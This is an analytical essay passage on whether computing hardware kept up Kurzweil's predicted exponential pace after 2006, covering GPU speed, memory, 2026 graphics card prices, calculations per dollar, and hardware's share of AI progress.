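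They also called rising clock speed the most important reason that graphics chips got faster, noting that it had tripled from about 600 megahertz. That figure is probably the clock speed of the chip as a whole. The arithmetic processors of the GeForce 8800 already ran at 1.35 gigahertz in 2006, and those of the RTX 5090 run at 2.41 gigahertz, so faster clocks contributed only a factor of 1.8 to the 303-fold gain in arithmetic speed. Having more processors contributed a factor of 170.

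### Bigger, hotter chips and slow memory

Nvidia got the rest of its growth by using more power and larger chips. Power use per card rose 3.8-fold between 2006 and 2025. A card as efficient as the RTX 5090 would do about 27 teraflops at the 2006 level of 150 watts, compared with the 5090's 105. Another 3.8-fold rise would bring a card to about 2,200 watts, more than an ordinary American wall socket can supply.

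The latest generation gained speed almost entirely from a larger chip and more power. The RTX 5090 is made with the same manufacturing process as the RTX 4090. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* puts its gain in arithmetic speed at 27 per cent, compared with 132 per cent for the previous generation. Its chip is about 23 per cent larger and it uses 28 per cent more power, so calculations per watt did not improve.

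Something similar happened between 2013 and 2015, when chip makers could not yet move beyond the 28-nanometre process. TechPowerUp describes the Titan X's chip as the largest ever made with that process. Its 2016 successor used a newer process, and arithmetic speed rose by two thirds in a little over a year.

Larger chips cost more because a single flaw can ruin a chip and, as Sun and colleagues point out, a smaller share of large chips pass inspection. If a factory left on average one flaw in every ten square centimetres, about 62 per cent of chips the size of the GeForce 8800's would have no flaws, but only 47 per cent of those the size of the RTX 5090's would. Makers can still sell many of the flawed chips by turning off the damaged parts. The full chip behind the RTX 5090 has 192 blocks of processors, and the card uses 170 of them. The chip's area is 750 square millimetres, close to the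 largest that factories can print in one piece.

Memory bandwidth grew 21-fold from 2006 to 2025, or 18 per cent a year, compared with Tamasi's rate of 60 per cent a year before 2007. Part of the earlier growth came from adding wires between the chip and its memory. The 2003 card had 128 wires and the GTX 200 had 512. The RTX 5090 also has 512, because the wires have to connect at the chip's edge, which does not get longer as transistors shrink. All growth in bandwidth since 2008 has therefore come from sending data faster along each wire.

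As a result, the RTX 5090 can do 234 operations for each number it fetches from memory, up from about 24 for the GeForce 8800 GTX, even by Nvidia's more generous count. To compensate, designers put more memory on the chip itself. The RTX 3090 had 6 megabytes in its main shared store of recent data, the RTX 4090 had 72 and the RTX 5090 has 96. That memory takes up space that could have held more processors.

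### Do generated frames count?

Since 2018 Nvidia has built two more kinds of circuit into its GeForce chips. One kind speeds up ray tracing, which works out the colour of a pixel by following light from the viewer's eye back into the scene. The chip has to find the first triangle that each ray hits. Software groups the triangles into boxes, and the boxes into larger boxes, so that the circuits can skip every triangle in a box that the ray misses. The other kind, called tensor cores, does the matrix multiplications that neural networks need.

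In 2011 Tamasi predicted that graphics cards would trace rays at 30 to 60 frames a second in 2015. The fastest card in 2011 managed 2. Ray-tracing hardware reached games three years later than he predicted, and the fastest chips then had only about half of the 32 teraflops he had expected in 2015.

Neural networks made up much of the difference. Nvidia's DLSS software lets the card trace only a few rays and uses a network to remove the speckles this leaves in the picture. Another network raises the picture's resolution, and a third creates new frames between those the card has drawn, up to three in each gap on the RTX 50 series. A card that draws a quarter of the pixels in one frame out of four calculates only one pixel in sixteen by the usual method.

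The white paper argues that this is how graphics will keep improving "even with Moore's Law coming to an end", and that image quality has been rising faster than Moore's law. It gives other examples of networks replacing long calculations. One network learns the lighting of a scene while the game runs, so the card can follow each ray for one bounce and estimate the rest. Another compresses textures, which cut the memory for the materials in one demonstration from 1,110 megabytes to 333. A third redraws faces to avoid the uncanny valley that Bau complained about in 2006.

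There is a good case for counting these reconstruction techniques as progress. People buy graphics cards to get pictures, and real-time graphics has always used shortcuts. A texture, for example, stands in for real surface detail that would take more computation to draw. Nvidia's engineers had already counted data compression as a gain in memory bandwidth. If players cannot tell a reconstructed picture from a fully calculated one, the card has done the same job with less arithmetic.

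Reviewers were less impressed, especially by the extra frames. Tom's Hardware wrote that it was "far less enamored" with them than Nvidia's marketing department. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* concluded that the card did not advance value or innovation, and that Nvidia could have sold it as a version of the RTX 4090.

The added frames make movement look smoother, but they do not make the game respond faster. Suppose a card draws 30 frames a second and a network adds three after each one. The screen shows 120 frames a second, but the game still responds to the player's actions only every 33 milliseconds. If the card drew all 120 frames itself, the game would respond every 8 milliseconds. The network also needs the next drawn frame before it can fill the gap, so the card has to delay showing that frame.

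Frame generation therefore deserves less credit than the methods that improve each picture, because it provides only part of the benefit that a higher frame rate used to bring. None of these methods makes the old forecasts correct, since those were about arithmetic, bandwidth and texture lookups. Some of the gain also comes from software rather than new chips, since Nvidia offers DLSS improvements to owners of its older RTX cards. The methods also use processing power, and TechRadar says the next generation of cards may need extra hardware to handle the load of DLSS 5, the newest version.

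The new measures also make it easy to overstate progress. With 8-bit numbers, the RTX 5090 performs 1,676 trillion AI operations per second, 27 per cent more than the RTX 4090's highest comparable figure of 1,321 trillion. Nvidia's product page *GeForce RTX 5090* gives the newer card's speed as 3,352 trillion, which suggests a 2.5-fold improvement, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers, which need about half as much hardware. Smaller numbers are an advantage for networks that tolerate them, as Nvidia says many do, but each halving in size can provide that gain only once.

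### Prices in 2026

The top GeForce was already getting more expensive before the shortages of 2026. Peddie estimates that an $800 card from 2007 would cost $1,270 in 2025 money, so the RTX 5090's list price of $1,999 was 57 per cent higher after inflation. Demand from AI data centres, which had already pushed up the price of disks, then pushed up the price of graphics cards too.

The table's prices for about September 2026 come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. The November price of the RTX 5090 comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*, and the other two November prices come from TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 to cost $3,000*. All are the lowest American prices reported in those articles.

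| Card | List price | About September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | $4,999 | $6,599 |
| RTX 5080 | $999 | $1,549 | about $2,000 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | $749 | $1,119 | $1,400 |
| RTX 5060 | $299 | $448 | – |
| RTX 5050 | $249 | $299 | – |

At list price, a teraflop from the RTX 5090 cost $19. By mid-November it cost $63, though the card was the same.

Much of the rise is due to the price of memory. The RTX 5060 Ti comes with either 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory. The two versions launched at $380 and $429, a difference of $49. By about September they cost $500 and $761, a difference of $261, more than five times as much. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of computer memory had risen 500 per cent in a year, as suppliers diverted it to companies building AI systems.

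More price increases seemed likely. *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month* (Leong, 2026) reported in early November that some versions of the RTX 5090 would go up by about another $500. According to UA.News' *Nvidia will cut production of graphics processors for gaming graphics cards*, an industry forum expected Nvidia to ship 20 to 30 per cent fewer gaming chips between November 2026 and January 2027, after a cut of 30 to 40 per cent in the first half of the year. Nvidia has not commented. According to the same report, Chinese distributors were advised to buy the RTX 3060 and RTX 3050 instead, which belong to a generation Nvidia launched in 2020.

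## Did computing keep its pace by moving to other technologies?

Disks and graphics cards both improved more slowly after 2006 than before. Kurzweil expected every technology to slow down and another to take its place, so this alone does not refute him. The test is whether people who moved to newer devices kept gaining at the old pace. Many people moved from disks to flash memory and from ordinary processors to graphics chips. Flash made storage respond much faster, but storage prices did not go back to falling as fast as they once had. Graphics chips gave a large one-time jump in calculations per dollar, followed by growth of roughly 30 per cent a year, whereas Cannon's computers had improved by 47 per cent a year between 1980 and 2006.

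### The end of faster clocks

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. By Coffee's figures, clock speed rose by almost 30 per cent a year from 1981 to 2001. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil extended this trend to 2016 using projections from the chip industry's 2002 roadmap. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that clock speed had left the trend in 2004, a year before the book came out, and ended up far below the roadmap's projections.

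The fastest processors ran at about 3.5 gigahertz in 2004. Growth of 30 per cent a year would have brought them to about 80 gigahertz by 2016, but the fastest desktop processors of the mid-2020s reach about 6, and only in bursts. Dennard scaling had failed, so raising clock speeds made chips hotter. Chip makers missed the target by a wide margin despite having an agreed plan and strong competitors, which counts against the idea that planning alone sustains a trend.

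Chipmakers put the extra transistors into more processing units, called cores, on each chip. This kept total calculation growing, but it did less to speed up any single task. Extra cores do not speed up a program that cannot be divided. If a tenth of a task has to run in sequence, 16 cores finish it 6.4 times faster than one core, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times faster.

Processors improved a great deal at work that divides well. Sun and colleagues found that transistor counts were still rising exponentially in 2019, partly because chips were getting bigger. They also found that one of Intel's server processors came close to a high-end gaming card in peak arithmetic speed, because it had many cores and each instruction worked on many numbers at once.

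### Memory chips

Computers use two main kinds of working memory. DRAM, the cheaper kind, holds each bit as a small electric charge and makes up most of a computer's memory. SRAM is faster, uses more transistors per bit, and mostly sits on the processor chip. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that the price trends of both had slowed.

The amount of DRAM that a dollar buys grew almost exactly exponentially for many years, then fell below that trend. Growth in chip capacity dropped from 59 to 41 per cent a year in 1998 and slowed again to 19 per cent a year between 2006 and 2010. Over 26 years, those rates would multiply capacity by about 165,000, 8,000 and 90.

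The price of SRAM fell steeply from 1980 to 1990 and more slowly after that.

Memory also moved to a new technology, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks DRAM chips and connects them to the processor with a great many wires. Nvidia began using it in 2016 in its data-centre GPUs, the chips it sells for scientific computing and AI. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, traced 102 of these chips from 2007 to 2025. The first with HBM could fetch 732 gigabytes a second, more than twice the previous generation's best, though it held only 16 gigabytes against 32. Bandwidth on chips with HBM then grew by 27 per cent a year.

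Chips with HBM also cost more, which cancelled most of the gain. Per dollar of the chip's price, memory capacity grew by 9 per cent a year and bandwidth by 8 per cent, so each took eight or nine years to double. These figures use the price of the whole chip, including its arithmetic circuits, so they understate how much the price of memory itself fell. But a buyer whose work depends on memory has to pay for the whole chip.

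### Flash

Flash memory stores bits as electric charge trapped in silicon and keeps them when the power is off. It has no moving arm or spinning platter, so it finds data in about a tenth of a millisecond, compared with around ten milliseconds for a disk. An ordinary flash drive can now handle hundreds of thousands of random requests a second, compared with 110 for the 750-gigabyte disk of 2006, so in random access the new technology far exceeded the old trend.

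Storage per dollar, however, grew more slowly after 2006. Kryder's fast server drive of 2006 cost about $4.73 a gigabyte. Fast business storage is now usually flash, and a 30-terabyte flash drive cost 11.5 cents a gigabyte in 2025. Storage per dollar therefore grew 41-fold in 19 years, or 22 per cent a year, compared with 51 per cent a year between the Seagate drives of 1980 and 2006. Using the August 2026 price, which was raised by a shortage, growth since 2006 was about 10 per cent a year.

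Flash has never been the cheapest way to store a gigabyte in bulk, so large flash drives would not appear on a chart of record low prices, like the series Nagy and colleagues used. A new technology can extend such a curve only once it costs less per gigabyte than the one it replaces.

Personal computer buyers gave up capacity when they switched from disks to flash. The $1,000 PC that ABC News described in 2008 had a 750-gigabyte disk, and many laptops at that price in 2025 had 512 gigabytes of flash. At the old growth rate of 55 per cent a year, the 2025 machine would have held about 1,300 terabytes. Buyers had good reason to prefer a small, fast drive to a large, slower one, but the switch did not continue the trend in capacity.

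Kurzweil was right that engineers would build upwards when flat chips reached their limits. Since 2013, flash makers have stacked memory cells in layers, now more than 300 deep. Stacking lowered the price of flash, but too slowly to return storage prices to their earlier trend.

### Calculations per dollar

Kurzweil's main measure was how much calculation a dollar buys, and here the optimists have a better case. Muehlhauser and Rieber found in 2014 that this measure was still growing exponentially, ten years after clock speed had stopped. They could not find the data behind Kurzweil's chart, so they extended Koh and Magee's collection with figures from hardware review sites. They doubted that the trend would last, partly because chips were starting to hold more transistors than they could switch on at once without overheating.

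The research group Epoch AI later studied graphics chips, which had by then become the main hardware for training AI. It merged two earlier datasets into one covering 470 chip models released between 2006 and 2021, and divided each chip's speed at calculating with 32-bit numbers by its price. A 32-bit number is stored in 32 binary digits. Smaller formats, such as 16-bit, are less precise but faster to calculate with. Epoch left out older cards because it could not verify their speeds or be sure the speeds were comparable.

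Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 per cent range of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Earlier estimates ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, and the group that produced the 1.5-year estimate corrected its data after Epoch found problems in it.

In a newer estimate, Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted a constant growth rate to Nvidia's data-centre chips up to 2025 and found that speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit ones. But the price of the chips also rose by 15 per cent a year, so 32-bit speed per dollar grew by 31 per cent a year, doubling every two and a half years. Epoch had found almost exactly the same rate with different chips and an earlier end date.

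| What is counted | Which chips | Growth per year | Gain if the rate lasted 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | Nvidia's best data-centre chip each year | 69% | 35,000-fold |
| 16-bit speed | All 102 data-centre chips | 62% | 16,000-fold |
| 32-bit speed | All 102 data-centre chips | 51% | 4,000-fold |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | All 102 data-centre chips | 41% | 940-fold |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 26 chips common in AI research (Epoch AI) | 40% | 810-fold |
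| 32-bit speed per dollar | All 470 chips (Epoch AI) | 33% | 280-fold |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | All 102 data-centre chips | 31% | 230-fold |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | Best value each month (Epoch AI) | 26% | 110-fold |
| 64-bit speed per dollar | Data-centre chips with few 64-bit circuits | 5% | 2.6-fold |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and every row is a fair description of something.

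Number format explains much of the spread. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the older ones. The 16-bit series therefore includes a one-time gain from switching to smaller numbers, as well as the gain from tensor cores, which Nvidia added in 2017. The first version of these cores multiplied two 4-by-4 grids of 16-bit numbers in one clock cycle, which takes 64 multiplications.

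The 32-bit series has a similar break in 2020, when tensor cores began to handle a format called TF32. A TF32 number has the range of a 32-bit number but only the precision of a 16-bit one, and the study counts it as 32-bit. Before 2020, speed on the ordinary circuits had stopped growing relative to memory bandwidth.

Scientists who need 64-bit precision did worst. Nvidia's 64-bit speed peaked in 2022 and then fell, because AI customers have little use for it and the circuits take up space. Nvidia's chips were improving steeply for those customers while getting slower for these scientists. Scientists can still buy from AMD, whose best chip of 2025 was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit work.

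The measured growth also depends on which chips are counted. Nvidia's best chips gained speed faster than its whole range did, but their price rose by 23 per cent a year, so their speed per dollar grew two or three percentage points more slowly. Epoch found that the chips AI researchers used improved faster than average, but warned that laboratories might simply have started buying better ones.

"Huang's law" is the popular name for a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that graphics chips improve 25-fold every five years, or 90 per cent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider such rates inflated because they mix number formats from 16 bits down to 4. Going from 32 bits to 4 usually makes a chip about eight times as fast, and that one-time gain spread over five years is equivalent to growth of 52 per cent a year.

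### One jump, counted or not

The result also depends on which machine is the starting point. Cannon's 2006 Dell carried out 10.4 billion instructions per second per $1,000. The GeForce 8800 GTX, released that November at about $600, carried out 577 billion calculations per second per $1,000. The RTX 5090, released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, carries out 52 trillion.

The gain from the Dell to the RTX 5090 is about 5,000-fold, or 60 per cent a year, which is faster than in 1980 to 2006. Starting from the GeForce instead, the gain is 91-fold, or 28 per cent a year, which is much slower. The two results differ because the GeForce was already 55 times better than the Dell on this measure, although both were on sale in the same year. This overstates the graphics cards' advantage, because it leaves out the cost of the computer around them and uses peak speeds that programs seldom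 reach. Still, people whose work suited a graphics chip gained a lot when they switched.

Across these three machines, computing kept its pace if the jump counts as part of the trend, and slowed by almost half if it doesn't. Such jumps do count in Kurzweil's chain of technologies, but a chain needs more of them, and nobody has found another 55-fold gain since. Graphics chips arrange transistors differently, but they are still flat silicon circuits, which are the fifth technology in his chain, and the sixth has yet to arrive.

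Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. The RTX 5090 fell short of that by a factor of about 190 in early 2025, and by about 630 at its November 2026 price. This miss settles part of the dispute, because Kurzweil chose the measure and the date himself. If calculations per dollar grew by 28 per cent a year from the card's level at list price, graphics cards would reach his figure around 2046.

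Counting 4-bit operations reduces the shortfall to a factor of 6. This is partly reasonable, because neural networks can work with low-precision numbers and Kurzweil was trying to match a brain. But most of the machines on his chart used much higher precision, so a 4-bit figure is not comparable with the earlier figures.

### What would count against it?

In *The Singularity Is Near* Kurzweil wrote that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace." Clock speed was already a counterexample. In a 2012 book he limited the claim to "the basic measures of price/performance and capacity". Muehlhauser and Rieber think it reasonable to emphasise price-performance, because most people care about what their money buys, not how the chip works. But choosing the measure after seeing the results is a problem, because with as many measures as the table has,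 and several possible starting points for each, at least one will usually be on trend.

A testable version of the claim would specify the quantity, the number format, the kind of machine and the growth rate in advance, and leave open only which technology produces the growth. Farmer and Lafond's formula then gives the size of shortfall that should count against it. Suppose someone in 2006 had 26 years of data, with year-to-year scatter like that of disk prices, and forecast that calculations per dollar would keep growing at 47 per cent a year. The forecast gain by 2025 would have been about 1,000-fold, with a 95 per cent range from 32-fold to 33,000-fold.

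The 91-fold and 5,000-fold gains both fall within that range. Computing may have slowed, but the figures are also consistent with steady growth and some bad luck. Yearly doubling, the rate Gray and Kurzweil gave for the years around 2000, fits the figures much less well. It implies a gain of about 260,000-fold, with a lower limit of about 8,000-fold, and even the Dell comparison falls short of that limit. Kurzweil's forecast misses by more because he expected doubling times to keep shrinking after that.

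The remaining defence of Kurzweil's theory is that the next technology may still arrive. His sequence of computing technologies had four changeovers in about 110 years, so a long wait would not be unusual. But he argued that pressure on the old technology produces the new one soon enough to prevent a gap. Improvement in clock speed, disks and DRAM slowed between about 1998 and 2010, and none has returned to its earlier rate, which is evidence against that part of the theory.

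### How much of AI's progress comes from hardware?

Many people would point to AI as proof that the old trend continued. Several early forecasts of machine intelligence, including Kurzweil's, were based on hardware trends. Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a later one in a 2020 report. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she estimated how much computation it would take to train a network that matches the human brain, and when an AI company could afford that much, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and rising budgets. She put the chance of transformative AI, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, at 10 per cent by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052.

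Epoch reads Cotra as assuming that calculations per dollar would double every 2.5 years. That forecast was accurate, but the rate was far slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil had in mind. The other two factors grew faster.

Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used to train large AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months, a 2.3- to 4-fold increase each year. The amount of 16-bit calculation chips provided per dollar grew only 1.4-fold a year, so the rest of the increase had to come from companies spending more.

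Algorithms are harder to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. In their equation, a model's ability is

C = k log F + b

where *F* is the number of operations used to train it, *k* is how much ability extra computation brings, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

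| Source of growth | Factor per year |
|---|---|
| More 16-bit calculation per dollar | 1.4 |
| More spending on training | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| Better algorithms | about 6 (range 1 to 50) |

Multiplying these gives growth of 14 to 24 times a year in effective computation. If chips had stopped getting cheaper, growth would still have been 10 to 17 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for about an eighth of the growth, but the share could be anywhere from 6 to 41 per cent because the estimate for algorithms is so uncertain. That estimate is based on three families of models, one of which gives a factor of 20 and the others 4 and 5.

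The split also leaves out how the three depend on one another. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help a lot in large training runs but little in small ones. If so, some of the gain that Ho and colleagues credit to algorithms would not have occurred without more computation.

Figures from inside the AI companies are consistent with the table. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in ability. Most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, though the largest may have taken more. Kaplan still called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

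OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a combined ability index, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, which draws on Kaplan's article. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss but scored only 137. The later stage of training made the difference. That stage uses computation too, but it can explain the rise without a sudden improvement in chips.

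AI progress has also accelerated in the strict sense. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, about when companies turned to this later stage of training. Ho and colleagues found the same break, but their method also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none. Over much the same period, growth in the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's top gaming cards fell from 40 to 11 per cent a year.

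Even the feedback that Kurzweil described now seems to run mainly through software. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR credited 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI itself. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, because the company would also have bought more computers to test its researchers' ideas. In the model Tadepalli uses, doubling research computers raises progress by 37 per cent, and a company can double them by spending more, whether or not chips improve.

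Fast progress in AI is therefore weak evidence that the hardware trend of 1980 to 2006 continued, because AI would have advanced quickly either way. Hardware improved more slowly, but AI still depended on that improvement over the long run. The amount of 16-bit calculation that a dollar buys grew 41 per cent a year, or about 470-fold between 2007 and 2025, so a training run that cost $100 million in 2025 would have cost about $47 billion at 2007 prices.
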